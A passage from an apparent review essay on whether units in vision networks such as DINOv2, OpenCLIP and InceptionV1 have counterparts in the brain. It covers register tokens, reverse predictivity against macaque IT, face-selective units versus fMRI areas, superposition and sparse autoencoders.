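The team then added one extra token, initially all zeros, and moved the register neurons' activity to it without retraining the network. This removed the outliers from the image patches and the stray bright spots from the attention maps, which show how strongly the network's summary token draws on each patch.

| Network and test | Original | Activity moved to an added token | Trained with registers |
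|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| DINOv2-L, labelling regions of a scene | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| DINOv2-L, locating objects without labels | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| OpenCLIP, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 77.4 | 77.5 | not available |
| OpenCLIP, locating objects without labels | 30.8 | 30.9 | not available |
| OpenCLIP, separating object from background by attention | 34.7 | 40.0 | not available |

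The largest gain is in locating objects with DINOv2-L. The algorithm used compares patches with one another, so it works less well when some tokens no longer describe their patch. OpenCLIP hardly improves on this test, probably because some of the features used already filter out the outliers. Its attention maps separate objects from the background better, although the share of correctly assigned pixels falls from 76.0% to 74.2%.

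The network needs this activity, but the activity can be moved to the added token. When the team set the register neurons to zero without moving their activity, OpenCLIP's performance at classifying ImageNet photographs from written labels fell by about 20%. Performance did not change when they moved the activity to the added token.

Moving an outlier onto a patch also erases much of the information the network would have kept about that patch. Jiang and colleagues used this to counter errors in which CLIP labels an object according to words written over it. They located the text with separate software and moved the outliers onto it. The share of images that CLIP mislabeled because of the text fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the text in the image itself gave about the same result.

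### Memory or a place to put attention

These interventions show where the large tokens come from, but what the tokens are for is less clear. Darcet and colleagues see them as memory. Another possibility comes from the way attention works. If a token gives another token *j* the score *s_j*, the attention weight is

w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

and the weights always add up to 1. A token that needs nothing from the others must still attend to something. A large token with nearly constant contents would give it somewhere harmless to do so. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who found that very large values in vision transformers act as constant biases in attention.

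The added token contains information about the whole image. A classifier using it alone reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for the token of a central patch. However, later layers may not need that information. When Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a classifier the registers of the mid-sized DINOv2 in addition to its usual inputs, accuracy went from 85.1% to 84.9%. Jiang and colleagues also report that a bias in the attention calculation can replace the large token, though they call this method preliminary.

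However, when they replaced four trained registers with a single token built from the registers' largest values, the effect on the other tokens was similar but not identical (cosine similarity 0.83). They take this as a sign that trained registers do more than hold large values. Both explanations may be partly right, and Baxevanakis and colleagues call the underlying cause an open question.

Later work has found related behaviour outside image classification. *Mind the Spike* (2026) describes large tokens that pass from a vision transformer into its attached language model. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a robot's control network gave 31.9% of its image attention to the same twelve grid cells, whatever its cameras showed. The attention maps followed the objects after the developers added registers, other tokens and a separate place for attention to go. They made these changes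 together, so the result does not show which one helped. The attention to the twelve cells did not depend on the image's contents, so it looks more like a constant bias than like memory stored in whichever patches are redundant.

### Could a brain have something similar?

Neither kind of unit can have an exact counterpart in the brain, because both depend on features that brains lack. The brain does not surround each stage of vision with zeros, so no neuron can detect them. It also has no interchangeable tokens. An experimenter can move a register neuron's activity to another patch because the same weights apply there and every other token can attend to it. A neuron in V1 has its own receptive field and connections, so moving its activity to another neuron would change its effect on the rest of the brain.

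The attention that makes the large tokens useful also works differently in brains. *GAttANet* (2021) points out that transformers build attention into the main forward pass, whereas in the brain a network of frontal and parietal areas sends attention signals back to the visual areas.

A neuron could still do a similar job by other means. The counterpart of a border unit might respond differently near the edge of the visual field and help later areas work out where things are. Brains have less need of this, since neurons with receptive fields at different places already carry information about location. *Random Padding Data Augmentation* (2023) remarks in passing that boundary effects are well researched in biological neural networks and cites two earlier works. The remark could guide a search, but it names no response type to compare with the border units. *Mind the Pad* borrows the terms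 "blind spot" and "foveation" from the eye, but the resemblance is loose. The eye's blind spot has no light-sensitive cells, but the traffic-light detector receives the pixels in its blind spot and then scores them wrongly.

Darcet and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues compare register neurons to computer memory. They do not propose a biological analogue or report searching for one, and neither do Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues in their work on border units. Physiologists may have described a suitable analogue under another name.

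The biological analogue depends on what the large tokens do. If they serve as memory, the analogue would be neurons whose receptive fields cover plain background but whose activity carries information about the rest of the scene. Recordings could test for this, but showing that recognition depends on these neurons would require silencing them. If the tokens mainly provide a constant bias, the analogue would be neurons whose activity stays about the same whatever the animal sees. A study that selects neurons for strong and varied responses to images would probably exclude them.

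## Statistical matching of whole layers to the brain

A single layer of a trained network can have thousands of units, too many to study each as closely as Schubert and colleagues studied the high-low frequency detectors. Researchers who want to know how much of a layer has a counterpart in the brain usually use regression. They show the same images to an animal and to a network, then calculate how well the responses of one predict the responses of the other. This covers every unit, including those that nobody can describe in words, but the result for each unit is a percentage that doesn't show what the unit responds to.

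### Prediction in two directions

The usual calculation goes from the network to the brain. For each recorded neuron, the researcher looks for a weighted sum of the units' responses that comes as close as possible to the neuron's own responses:

r̂(s) = b + Σ w_u · a_u(s)

Here *a_u(s)* is the response of unit *u* to image *s*, *w_u* is that unit's weight and *b* is a constant. The common method, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

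Σ (r(s) − r̂(s))² + λ Σ w_u²

where *r(s)* is the neuron's measured response and *λ* is a positive number. The first sum runs over images and measures the error. The second runs over units and penalises large weights, which limits how far the formula can fit noise when there are more units than images.

The researcher then tests the weights on images that were not used to fit them. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes this procedure for Brain-Score, a benchmark of how similar networks are to primate brains and behaviour. The procedure fits the weights on 90% of the images, predicts the brain responses to the remaining 10%, and does this ten times with different images held out.

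Explained variance expresses the result as a percentage. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, calculate it as

EV = 100 · c² / (ρ_1 · ρ_2)

where *c* is the correlation between predicted and observed responses on the held-out images. The *ρ*'s are the reliabilities of the two sets of responses, meaning how well one half of the repeated measurements agrees with the other half. If *c* is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the explained variance is 0.36 / 0.72, or 50%. Without the correction it would be 36%, and a noisy neuron would make the network look worse than it is.

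The average over all neurons is the network's forward predictivity. Reverse predictivity instead uses the neurons to predict each unit and averages over the units.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose that the recorded neurons carry only a signal A, and that a network has one unit for A and another for an independent signal B:

| Image | Neuron (spikes per second) | Unit for A | Unit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
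| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron's response is always 4 times the response of the unit for A, plus 3, so forward prediction is perfect and the unit for B gets a weight of zero. In reverse, the neuron's response predicts the unit for A perfectly but doesn't help predict the unit for B, so the best guess for B is 0.5 for every image. The explained variance is 100% for the first unit and 0% for the second, an average of 50%.

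If the network had nine units for signals unrelated to A instead of one, reverse predictivity would fall to 10% and forward predictivity would still be 100%. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a high forward score about how many units lack a counterpart. Reverse predictivity, in turn, doesn't detect neurons that lack a counterpart in the network. A network with only the unit for A would score 100% in reverse even if the brain also had neurons for B, C and D.

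### The asymmetry in macaque cortex

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) introduced the reverse measure and applied it to recordings from macaque IT. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 1,320 natural or naturalistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, against various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects in outlines, drawings and other artistic styles.

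Networks with high forward predictivity explained about half the variance in IT but often contained units that the IT recordings could not predict. Muzellec and Kar call the well-predicted units "common" and the poorly predicted ones "unique". When they used each monkey's neurons to predict the other's, the results were similar in both directions. They take this to confirm that the asymmetry between networks and brains is a real mismatch.

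Kostousov and colleagues, who adopted the same terms, define common units as the 20% of a layer with the highest reverse predictivity and unique units as the 20% with the lowest. Every layer has a lowest 20%, so units can be labeled unique even when the neurons predict every unit in the layer well, which makes the scores more informative than the label.

Muzellec and Kar (2025) report in *Beyond One-Way Mapping* that the common, best-predicted units were also better than the worst-predicted ones at predicting how accurately humans and macaques tell objects apart. This held across object categories. Similarly, the IT neurons that another monkey's neurons predicted best were better predictors of human behaviour.

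This link makes it less likely that the unique units carry something important for recognition that the recordings missed. But it could have a fairly mundane cause. With ten kinds of object in the set, the strongest signals in almost any visual system will be about which object is present. Units that carry those signals will be easier to predict from neurons, and more useful for predicting choices, than units that respond to some detail of the background.

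Kar told York University that today's networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies the brain may not use. Reverse predictivity alone cannot establish this, because it shows that a unit carries a signal missing from the recorded neurons, but not whether the network depends on that signal. To find out, researchers would have to silence the unique units and measure how much recognition performance drops, as Jiang and colleagues did with the register neurons in OpenCLIP.

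Muzellec and Kar found that a network's reverse predictivity depends on the dimensionality of its features, its training objective, and its adversarial robustness, or resistance to tiny changes chosen to make it misclassify an image. Kostousov and colleagues report that the asymmetry was especially large in contrastive networks, which learn without labels by representing two altered copies of the same photograph similarly and different photographs differently.

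A unit's score also depends on the images and the brain area. The watermark unit that Bykov and colleagues found in ResNet18 would probably respond very little to images without watermarks, so there would be almost no variation to predict. A high-low frequency detector might look unique compared with IT, even though mouse V1 has a partial counterpart. For a single unit, "unique" means that researchers looked for a counterpart in one brain area, with one set of images, and did not find one.

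### Whether too few neurons explain it

The most serious objection is that the recordings sample too few neurons. They cover a few hundred sites at most, while IT contains millions of neurons. A unit may look unique because the neurons that match it were not near an electrode.

This effect could be large. Suppose that IT and a network layer carry the same 1,000 independent signals, all equally strong, and that every neuron and every unit is a random mixture of them. The layer has thousands of units, so together they capture all the signals and can predict any neuron perfectly. But 168 neurons can capture only 168 independent combinations of the signals, so on average they explain 168/1,000, or about 17%, of a unit's variance. Forward predictivity would be 100% and reverse predictivity about 17%, even though the layer carries no signal that IT lacks.

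The same calculation predicts a symmetric result between monkeys. With 168 neurons recorded in each, either sample would explain about 17% of the variance in the other. Symmetry rules out a regression method that favours one direction whatever the data, but it does not rule out the shortage of recorded neurons as an explanation. The level of prediction is more informative than the symmetry, because if one monkey's neurons predict the other's much better than they predict the network's units, the shortage cannot be the whole explanation.

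Another kind of comparison suggests that small samples of neurons can be enough to reveal agreement between two brains. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* uses 100 neurons from V4 and IT in each of two monkeys. The researchers train a classifier on each monkey's responses to distinguish kinds of object, then check whether the two classifiers' outputs correlate across the same images. The results were highly consistent between the monkeys, while deep networks, including adversarially trained ones, diverged from both. This counts against sampling as the full explanation, but only for signals that help to distinguish the categories. These are probably among the strongest signals in IT, so a small sample is least likely to miss them.

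Real signals aren't equally strong, and this changes the calculation a lot. Suppose the strength of the *i*-th strongest signal is proportional to 1/i^α. With α = 0 all the signals are equal, and a larger α concentrates the variance in fewer of them. The most that 168 neurons could explain is then the share of the variance in the 168 strongest signals:

| α | Share of variance in the strongest 168 of 1,000 signals |
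|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 76% |

Kostousov and colleagues changed this property in real networks by training contrastive ResNet-50 networks with an added penalty that pushed one late layer towards a chosen α. They then compared that layer with recordings from 168 IT sites, averaged over 50 presentations of each of 3,200 images. Reverse predictivity was 29% in the networks with the highest α, compared with 12% in the ordinary network.

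The 168 sites were the same throughout, so the number of neurons cannot by itself set the score. The penalty did not necessarily make the units more like neurons, however. The calculation above predicts higher reverse scores whenever variance is concentrated in fewer signals, whether or not the brain has those particular signals. Earlier recordings suggest that α is about 1 in visual cortex. If the scores had improved because α became closer to the brain's value, the improvement should have levelled off near 1, but it continued beyond that point.

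Forward predictivity also fell. Kostousov and colleagues call the reduction modest, but they combine the two scores as

BPI = 2 · forward · reverse / (forward + reverse)

and report that this index rose from about 20% to 31%. Together with the reverse scores, these rounded figures imply that forward predictivity was about 33% after the change and at least 44% before it. The penalty therefore made the layer easier to predict partly at the cost of what it could predict about the brain.

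Another possibility is that the neurons can carry the missing signals but didn't do so during the recordings, because the monkeys were viewing the images without a task. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares passive viewing with active object recognition. Forward predictivity was higher during passive viewing. Reverse predictivity did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.577), so giving the monkeys a task did not make the networks' units noticeably easier to predict.

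Plotting each unit's reverse score against the number of neurons used would test the sampling objection more directly. If the scores of unique units are still rising once all the recorded neurons are included, more recordings might reveal a match. Researchers could also train the same network twice from different random weights and use 168 units from one copy to predict the other. Any units that look unique in this comparison would result from the sample size or from chance differences between training runs. Muzellec's *Software & Code* page offers tools for model-to-model comparisons as well as those involving monkeys, so other researchers could run this control with little extra work.

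### Faces, bodies and scenes in the human brain

Some units have an obvious candidate counterpart. Networks trained on photographs contain units that respond more to faces than to anything else, and the fusiform face area, a patch of human cortex, does the same. The extrastriate body area responds most to bodies, and the parahippocampal place area responds most to scenes. Researchers found these areas with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

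In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) tested whether such units match these areas in more than the category they respond to most. Many response patterns meet the usual definition of a face-selective unit. For example, a unit that responds to every face with a value of 10 meets it whether its response to everything else is 0 or 8.

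The researchers selected units with a procedure that neuroscientists use on people. They showed each network 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, along with 144 scrambled images. A face unit had to respond significantly more to faces than to each of the other types. All 36 trained networks in the results (the methods section counts 35) had units for faces, bodies and scenes, and these units kept their preferences on new images. None of 20 untrained networks met the same criterion for the three categories, so training seems necessary for this kind of selectivity.

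To compare the units with brains, Dipani and Ratan Murty used fMRI recordings from eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs three times. For each photograph, they averaged the responses of all the selected voxels in an area, and did the same for the selected units. They then correlated the two sets of averages and corrected for noise with the reliabilities, as in the formula for explained variance but without squaring the result. Because the reliabilities are estimates, the corrected correlation can slightly exceed 1.

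*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues that a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's by no more than one individual's differs from another's. This standard is hard for the networks to meet because the eight people were almost interchangeable, with median correlations between them of 0.98 for the face area, 0.99 for the body area and 1.01 for the place area.

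Even the best network, a vision transformer called SigLIP2, fell well short of this. Its correlation was lower than the correlation between people by 0.32 for faces, 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes. The researchers had selected it using a different set of photographs, so its selection did not depend on luck with the test photographs. Several other human category-selective areas, including the body area, typically resembled the human face area more than the networks' face units did.

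The gaps were larger when the researchers kept the voxels and units separate instead of averaging them. For each pair of photographs, they measured how much the response patterns across voxels or units differed, then compared the resulting tables of differences. With this method, the gaps for SigLIP2 were 0.43, 0.62 and 0.75.

The choice of units could have produced such gaps, since selecting them with different sets of test images gave quite different units in the same network. But with an alternative set, the median gaps in averaged responses were still between 0.22 and 0.26.

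Some of the differences are easy to describe. The networks' face units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and their body units depended heavily on whether limbs were visible. The human place area responded much less to scenes containing people, while the networks' scene units changed less. Dipani and Ratan Murty formed these hypotheses using one person and one network, then tested them on the other seven people, new photographs and ten other networks. This makes the hypotheses more credible than patterns picked out afterwards.

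Removing the category-selective units also made little difference to how well a layer predicted these brain areas by regression. Using only those units made the predictions substantially worse. A network can therefore predict the face area well by combining units that are not face-selective. This is another reason not to treat a high forward score as evidence that particular units have counterparts in the brain.

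This evidence doesn't show how closely a face unit matches a single neuron. A voxel in these data is 1.8 millimetres across and probably contains more than a hundred thousand neurons, and the main comparison averages many voxels. Suppose half the neurons in a face area respond only to human faces and half only to animal faces. Their average response would be the same for both, so a unit that responds only to human faces would look like a poor match even though it behaves exactly like half the neurons. This is compatible with the finding that face units exaggerate the difference between human and animal faces.

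Averaging also affects the comparison between people, because individual neurons can differ greatly from one person to the next while the averages over a whole area agree almost perfectly. A correlation of 0.98 between two people's face areas does not mean that each neuron in one has a close match in the other, and it would be unreasonable to expect such a match from a single unit. The results show that the selected units differ as a group from the selected voxels, but not whether some of the units have counterparts among single neurons.

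### One-to-one matches and comparisons between animals

In 2018, Luke Arend and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that many single units in object-recognition networks match individual neurons in visual cortex, with stronger matches in networks that recognise objects better. A single matching unit is closer to the everyday meaning of "counterpart" than a weighted sum of thousands of units. But a layer has far more units than anyone has recorded neurons, so even if every recorded neuron matched a unit, most of the units might still have no counterpart.

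One-to-one matching is also too strict a test between two brains. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose comparing a network with a brain by the same rules that work between two brains. They look for the strictest set of mathematical functions that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. A network should be allowed only as much flexibility in matching a brain as animals need to match each other.

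They tested several methods on recordings from 31 mice, on fMRI data from people, and on artificial "animals", which were copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. Soft matching, which pairs individual units or neurons but allows the two populations to differ in size, gave the least accurate predictions in all three cases. Many neurons in one mouse therefore have no close individual match among those recorded in another, so lacking a one-to-one partner does not distinguish an artificial unit from many biological neurons.

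Stricter matching was not better at telling brain areas apart either. Thobani and colleagues scored each method by

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where *a* is the average dissimilarity between the same area in different animals and *b* is the average dissimilarity between different areas. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, the score is 0.75. If a strict method makes even the same areas look different, so that *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.9, the score is only 0.22. In the mice and in people, soft matching scored lower than ridge regression for roughly this reason.

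Ridge regression was only moderately accurate at predicting the middle layers of one copy of the network from those of another, even though the copies differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training images. The cause was a smooth form of rectification, which brings negative sums close to zero instead of exactly to zero. The copies' responses were close to weighted sums of each other before this step but not after it.

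For example, suppose one copy has units for signals A and B, and the other has a unit for A − B. When A = 1 and B = −1, the first copy gives 1 and 0 after rectification, and the second gives 2. When B = −3 instead, the first copy's responses are unchanged, but the second gives 4. No formula applied to the first copy's rectified responses can therefore predict the second copy's response in both cases, although subtracting B from A before rectification would. The simulated networks use a smoother function that preserves some information about negative values, so Thobani and colleagues could largely correct the problem by inverting the function, fitting the weights and applying the function again. A similar, approximate correction also improved predictions between mice.

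This matters for reverse predictivity because Kostousov and colleagues measured it with ridge regression, which the tools on *Software & Code* also use by default. Neurons may fail to predict some of the variance in a network's units for the same reason that one copy of a network fails to predict some of the variance in another. It is hard to say how much of the unpredicted variance this explains without a comparison that treats both cases alike.

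Thobani and colleagues also tested how well networks and brains predict each other. For the human brain, they used a family of networks, some of them topographic, meaning that each unit has a place on a simulated sheet of cortex and training encourages neighbouring units to respond similarly. The networks differed little in how well they predicted the brain but strongly in how well the brain predicted them, and this second measure favoured topographic networks with a moderate preference for similar neighbours. They note that predicting networks from the brain can expose spurious features in a network, which agrees with Muzellec and Kar's argument.

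This work relaxes the demand for one-to-one matches and shows that the direction most studies have used is poor at revealing which units lack counterparts. It doesn't show that most units have counterparts. The sampling question also remains open, since Thobani and colleagues list the effect of recording only some of the neurons as a problem for future work on the reverse direction.

A unit's presence in other networks may be a useful clue while that question remains open. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) summarises each of 162 networks by 50 dimensions and measures how widely each dimension recurs in the others. Networks with more universal dimensions were better at predicting recordings from IT in two macaques, with a correlation of 0.74. This is a forward comparison between whole networks, so it provides little evidence about any single unit.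 But it suggests that a physiologist with limited recording time should look for response types that many networks share, such as the high-low frequency detectors, before those found in only one.

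## Whether single units are the right thing to compare

In many comparisons between networks and brains, researchers look for a neuron that responds like a given unit. This assumes that single units are natural pieces of a network to compare. But a network can divide the same information among its units in many ways, so a unit may resemble no neuron simply because the brain divides the information differently.

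### Two signals, divided differently

Suppose a brain area has two neurons that carry independent signals *f_1* and *f_2*, each with a mean of zero and the same variance. A network layer carries the same signals, but its two units mix them:

u_1 = (f_1 + f_2) / √2

u_2 = (f_1 − f_2) / √2

Since the signals are independent, *u_1* correlates with *f_1* only because it contains part of *f_1*, and the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three pairs have correlations of the same size, one of them negative, so no neuron explains more than half the variance of either unit. The layer still preserves both signals exactly, because (u_1 + u_2)/√2 equals *f_1* and (u_1 − u_2)/√2 equals *f_2*.

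If *f_1* measured how furry an image patch is and *f_2* how bright it is, *u_1* would respond most to bright fur and *u_2* to dark fur. A physiologist who had seen only neurons that respond to fur alone or to brightness alone might mistake both units for new response types.

The alternative is to compare directions, which are fixed weightings of the units in a layer. In this example, equal parts of *u_1* and *u_2* give back *f_1*. The objection applies only partly to reverse predictivity, which predicts each unit from a weighted sum of neurons and would score 100% on both units here. It does apply to one-to-one matching, and the problem grows with the number of signals each unit mixes. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that if each unit mixes *n* signals equally and each neuron carries one, the best correlation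 falls to 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three signals.

### More features than units

In the example there are as many units as signals. A layer may also represent more features than it has units, where a feature is some property of the image, such as the presence of a cat. This is called superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, define it as

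y = A z

where *z* lists the strengths of *n* features, *y* lists the responses of *m* units, *A* is a table of weights, and *m* is smaller than *n*. Two units can represent three features like this:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

The pair of responses identifies all three features, but unit 1 responds to both cats and cars, which makes it polysemantic. A photograph of a cat with a bird produces the same responses as a car, so the arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. When few features are active at once, the number of units needed can be much smaller than the number of features. For randomly chosen weights and *k* active features out of *n*, it grows in proportion to k · ln(n/k). With 10 of 1,000 features active, that expression is about 46.

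Physiologists would not expect to find a neuron for both cats and cars, and the same network trained again might well group the features differently. Longon and colleagues saw this in pairs of very small networks, which they trained from different random starting weights to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair had features in common but spread them differently across their units, and for almost every unit, the closest match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

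Superposition can also lower regression scores, including those used in reverse predictivity. Liu and colleagues consider two systems that represent the same *n* features with *m* units each, using unrelated random weights. When *m* is much smaller than *n*, one system explains only about *m*/*n* of the variance in the other, or 10% for 100 units and 1,000 features. The sampling objection to reverse predictivity relied on the same arithmetic, but recording more neurons would solve only the sampling problem. In their simulations, two systems that shared only some features could even score higher than two with identical features, if the second pair packed its features more tightly.

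How much this affects comparisons with IT depends on whether the brain uses superposition, which Longon and colleagues call uncertain. IT has far more neurons than a layer has units, so it may have less need to pack features together.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the packing. It takes the list *x* of a layer's responses at one image position and rewrites it as

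x ≈ b + Σ f_i · d_i

Each *d_i* is a direction, *f_i* is the strength of that feature, and *b* is a constant. The set of directions is called the dictionary and is usually larger than the number of units. Training adjusts the directions to make the copy accurate while keeping most of the strengths at zero. A common way to do this is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

where *x̂* is the copy and *λ* sets the price of using features.

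In the table above, the responses to a car are (1, 1). The autoencoder could represent them as a cat plus a bird, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Or it could learn a separate direction for cars, with equal weights on both units and a length of 1. The penalty would then be only √2, or about 1.41, so if cars are common enough, the autoencoder learns a car feature.

The method works only if each feature is absent most of the time. If *f_1* and *f_2* in the earlier example both followed a normal distribution, a plot of the two units' responses would be a round cloud, and the neurons' axes would look no different from any others. If each signal were usually zero, most points would lie along two lines, and the autoencoder could find those lines.

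Liu and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, for example a dog feature into features for different breeds. A general feature may also fail to respond in cases that a more specific feature covers, which researchers call absorption. A feature that seems to have no biological counterpart could therefore disappear if researchers retrain the autoencoder or change its dictionary size.

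The benefit also seems to depend on the layer. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks and pairs of vision transformers on ImageNet. Autoencoder features matched one-to-one between the two networks in a pair better than units did in late layers, but worse in a middle layer of ResNet-50. The researchers suggest that simpler features may already have their own units in that middle layer, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits. If so, comparing single units is more defensible for curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors than for units near the end of a network.

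Autoencoder features also predicted fMRI responses in human visual cortex better than the original units did, by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. This is some evidence that the features are closer to what the brain represents, though Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder might be constructing new features as well as separating existing ones. The result, like any forward score, also doesn't show which features lack a counterpart in the brain.

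### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues studied in InceptionV1 leave gaps between their preferred orientations, so a biological neuron tuned to one of those gaps would have had no matching unit. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) and tested the resulting features with the same kind of drawn curves as the earlier study. Some features closely matched the known units, and others filled several of the gaps.

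A simplified calculation shows how a layer can represent an orientation for which it has no unit. Suppose a unit that prefers orientation φ responds to a curve at orientation θ with cos(θ − φ), and that units exist for 40 and 60 degrees but not for 50. Then

cos(θ − 50°) = [cos(θ − 40°) + cos(θ − 60°)] / (2 · cos 10°)

With cosine tuning, adding the responses of the two existing units and dividing by 1.97 gives exactly the response of the missing one. Real curve detectors are more sharply tuned, so the result would only approximate it.

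Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations, which would make it look like a good candidate for having no counterpart. The autoencoder divided it mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty on using features. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature's strongest response fell and those of the single-curve features grew. This supports the view that the unit mixes two ordinary curve detectors, but it also shows how much the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the work as a very early report built on examples, and it includes no comparison with brains.

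Autoencoder features may not be the right things to compare either. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that InceptionV1 represents the orientation of a curve as one continuous quantity, and that each unit or autoencoder feature covers only part of its range. Their method gives each feature a small block of directions instead of a single direction. One block responded to curves at every orientation, and the pattern of activity within it indicated the curve's orientation.

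They then broke the block's activity down into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve turns through a full circle. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first distinguishes all orientations, while the second treats a curve and its upside-down copy alike. The researchers compare this to the way V1 and V2 represent orientation, and predict that deeper layers will contain something like V4's code for curvature and position. They relied on published physiology and made no new recordings.

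On this account, the number of curve detectors depends on how one divides the layer. Counting units gives ten, counting autoencoder features gives more, and counting blocks gives one. It therefore makes little sense to ask which of the ten units has no counterpart in the brain. A better question is whether the network and the brain both represent the orientation of curves, and they appear to.

### Features that respond everywhere except on the object

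Autoencoders can also reveal candidates that nobody would have found by looking at single units. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 features from a version of DINOv2 that represents each token with 768 numbers. On average, at most eight features were active per token, and the features together reproduced more than 88% of the variance in the tokens. To make the results more repeatable, the researchers required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of activity that occurs in the network. The features were spread over many units, so inspecting the 768 units one at a time would probably have missed many of them.

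For many ImageNet labels, the most useful features included one that the researchers call an "Elsewhere" feature. In a photograph of a rabbit, it is active on the tokens around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself. A plain background detector would do the same, but the "Elsewhere" feature stops being active on the background when the rabbit is covered. It seems to signal that the object is in the image but not at this position.

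The researchers do not compare these features with neurons or report looking for a counterpart. A neuron with the same selectivity would have a receptive field on the background and respond only when a particular kind of object was somewhere else in view. Attention can bring information about the object to any token in a vision transformer, and feedback from later areas might do the same in a brain. An experimenter could test this by recording from neurons with receptive fields on the background while adding and removing an object far from those fields.

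The researchers relate other features to biology. Among the features most useful for judging depth, they found groups that respond to perspective lines, to shading and shadows, and to abrupt changes between fine and coarse texture. They describe these as consistent with depth cues from visual neuroscience, and for the texture group they cite the 2021 study of high-low frequency detectors. DINOv2 is a transformer trained without labels, so the texture group suggests that this response is not limited to convolutional networks trained to name objects. However, they identified the group by altering photographs and inspecting examples, and did not measure tuning curves like those for the units in InceptionV1.

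Hundreds of other features were active only on the added register tokens. Those the researchers inspected seemed to respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or the distortion of a wide-angle lens. This fits the idea that trained registers serve as memory.

### Why single axes may still matter

Liu and colleagues concede that neurons' tuning is strikingly similar across individuals and species, from complex cells in V1 to face-selective cells. They regard this similarity as a partial counterargument to their own assumption that two systems mix their features in unrelated ways. If only the information in a whole population mattered, the tuning of each neuron would be arbitrary, and there would be no reason for two animals to have neurons with the same tuning.

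In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues point out that many popular measures of similarity disregard the tuning of neurons. They ask whether some axes are privileged, meaning that systems use them more consistently than others. Longon and colleagues summarise a 2024 version of the work as evidence that such axes exist, since units in different networks have similar tuning curves, as do neurons or voxels in different individuals. But a shared axis need not carry a single feature, because, as Longon and colleagues note, separate networks might all arrive at the same mixture of features.

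*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that networks develop units for particular categories even without information about which categories matter biologically. The biological importance of faces or food could therefore explain why brains have axes for them, but not why these networks have such units. The paper considers whether rectification and similar steps, which act on each unit separately, make some axes more useful than others. The calculation with *f_1* and *f_2* leaves out rectification. Adding it would generally break the equivalence between neurons and units, much as it did between the copies of one network that Thobani and colleagues compared.

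Another reply is that a matching direction in a population of neurons may not play the same role as the unit. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle point out in *Representation with a capital 'R'* that an experimenter can tell houses from chairs using the activity of face-selective neurons. That information may still contribute nothing to how the brain recognises houses or chairs.

They also show that two directions, or weighted combinations of units, can match a brain area equally well and still depend on units that the network uses for different things. They predicted the average response of one person's fusiform face area from a single layer of AlexNet with two regressions. One allowed any weights, and the other allowed only positive weights and favoured using few units. The two were about equally accurate on 1,000 new images. For each regression, they then removed the 1% of units with the largest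 weights and measured which ImageNet labels the network got wrong more often. The two patterns of damage had a correlation of only 0.149. With positive weights, the worst-affected labels included several whose photographs contain faces, such as "trombone" and "balance beam". With unrestricted weights, they included "container ship" and "pole".

Single units sometimes match single neurons closely. In 2021, Irina Higgins and colleagues compared neurons from a face area in macaque IT with a network trained to compress and reconstruct pictures of faces. The training encouraged disentangled units, which each capture one independent way that faces vary, such as age. Individual neurons corresponded more closely to these units than to those of networks trained to classify images. This suggests that the axes of some neurons are meaningful, and that a classifier's units may fail to match them because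 of how the classifier divides information among its units. Faces vary in relatively few ways, so the result may not extend to natural images in general.

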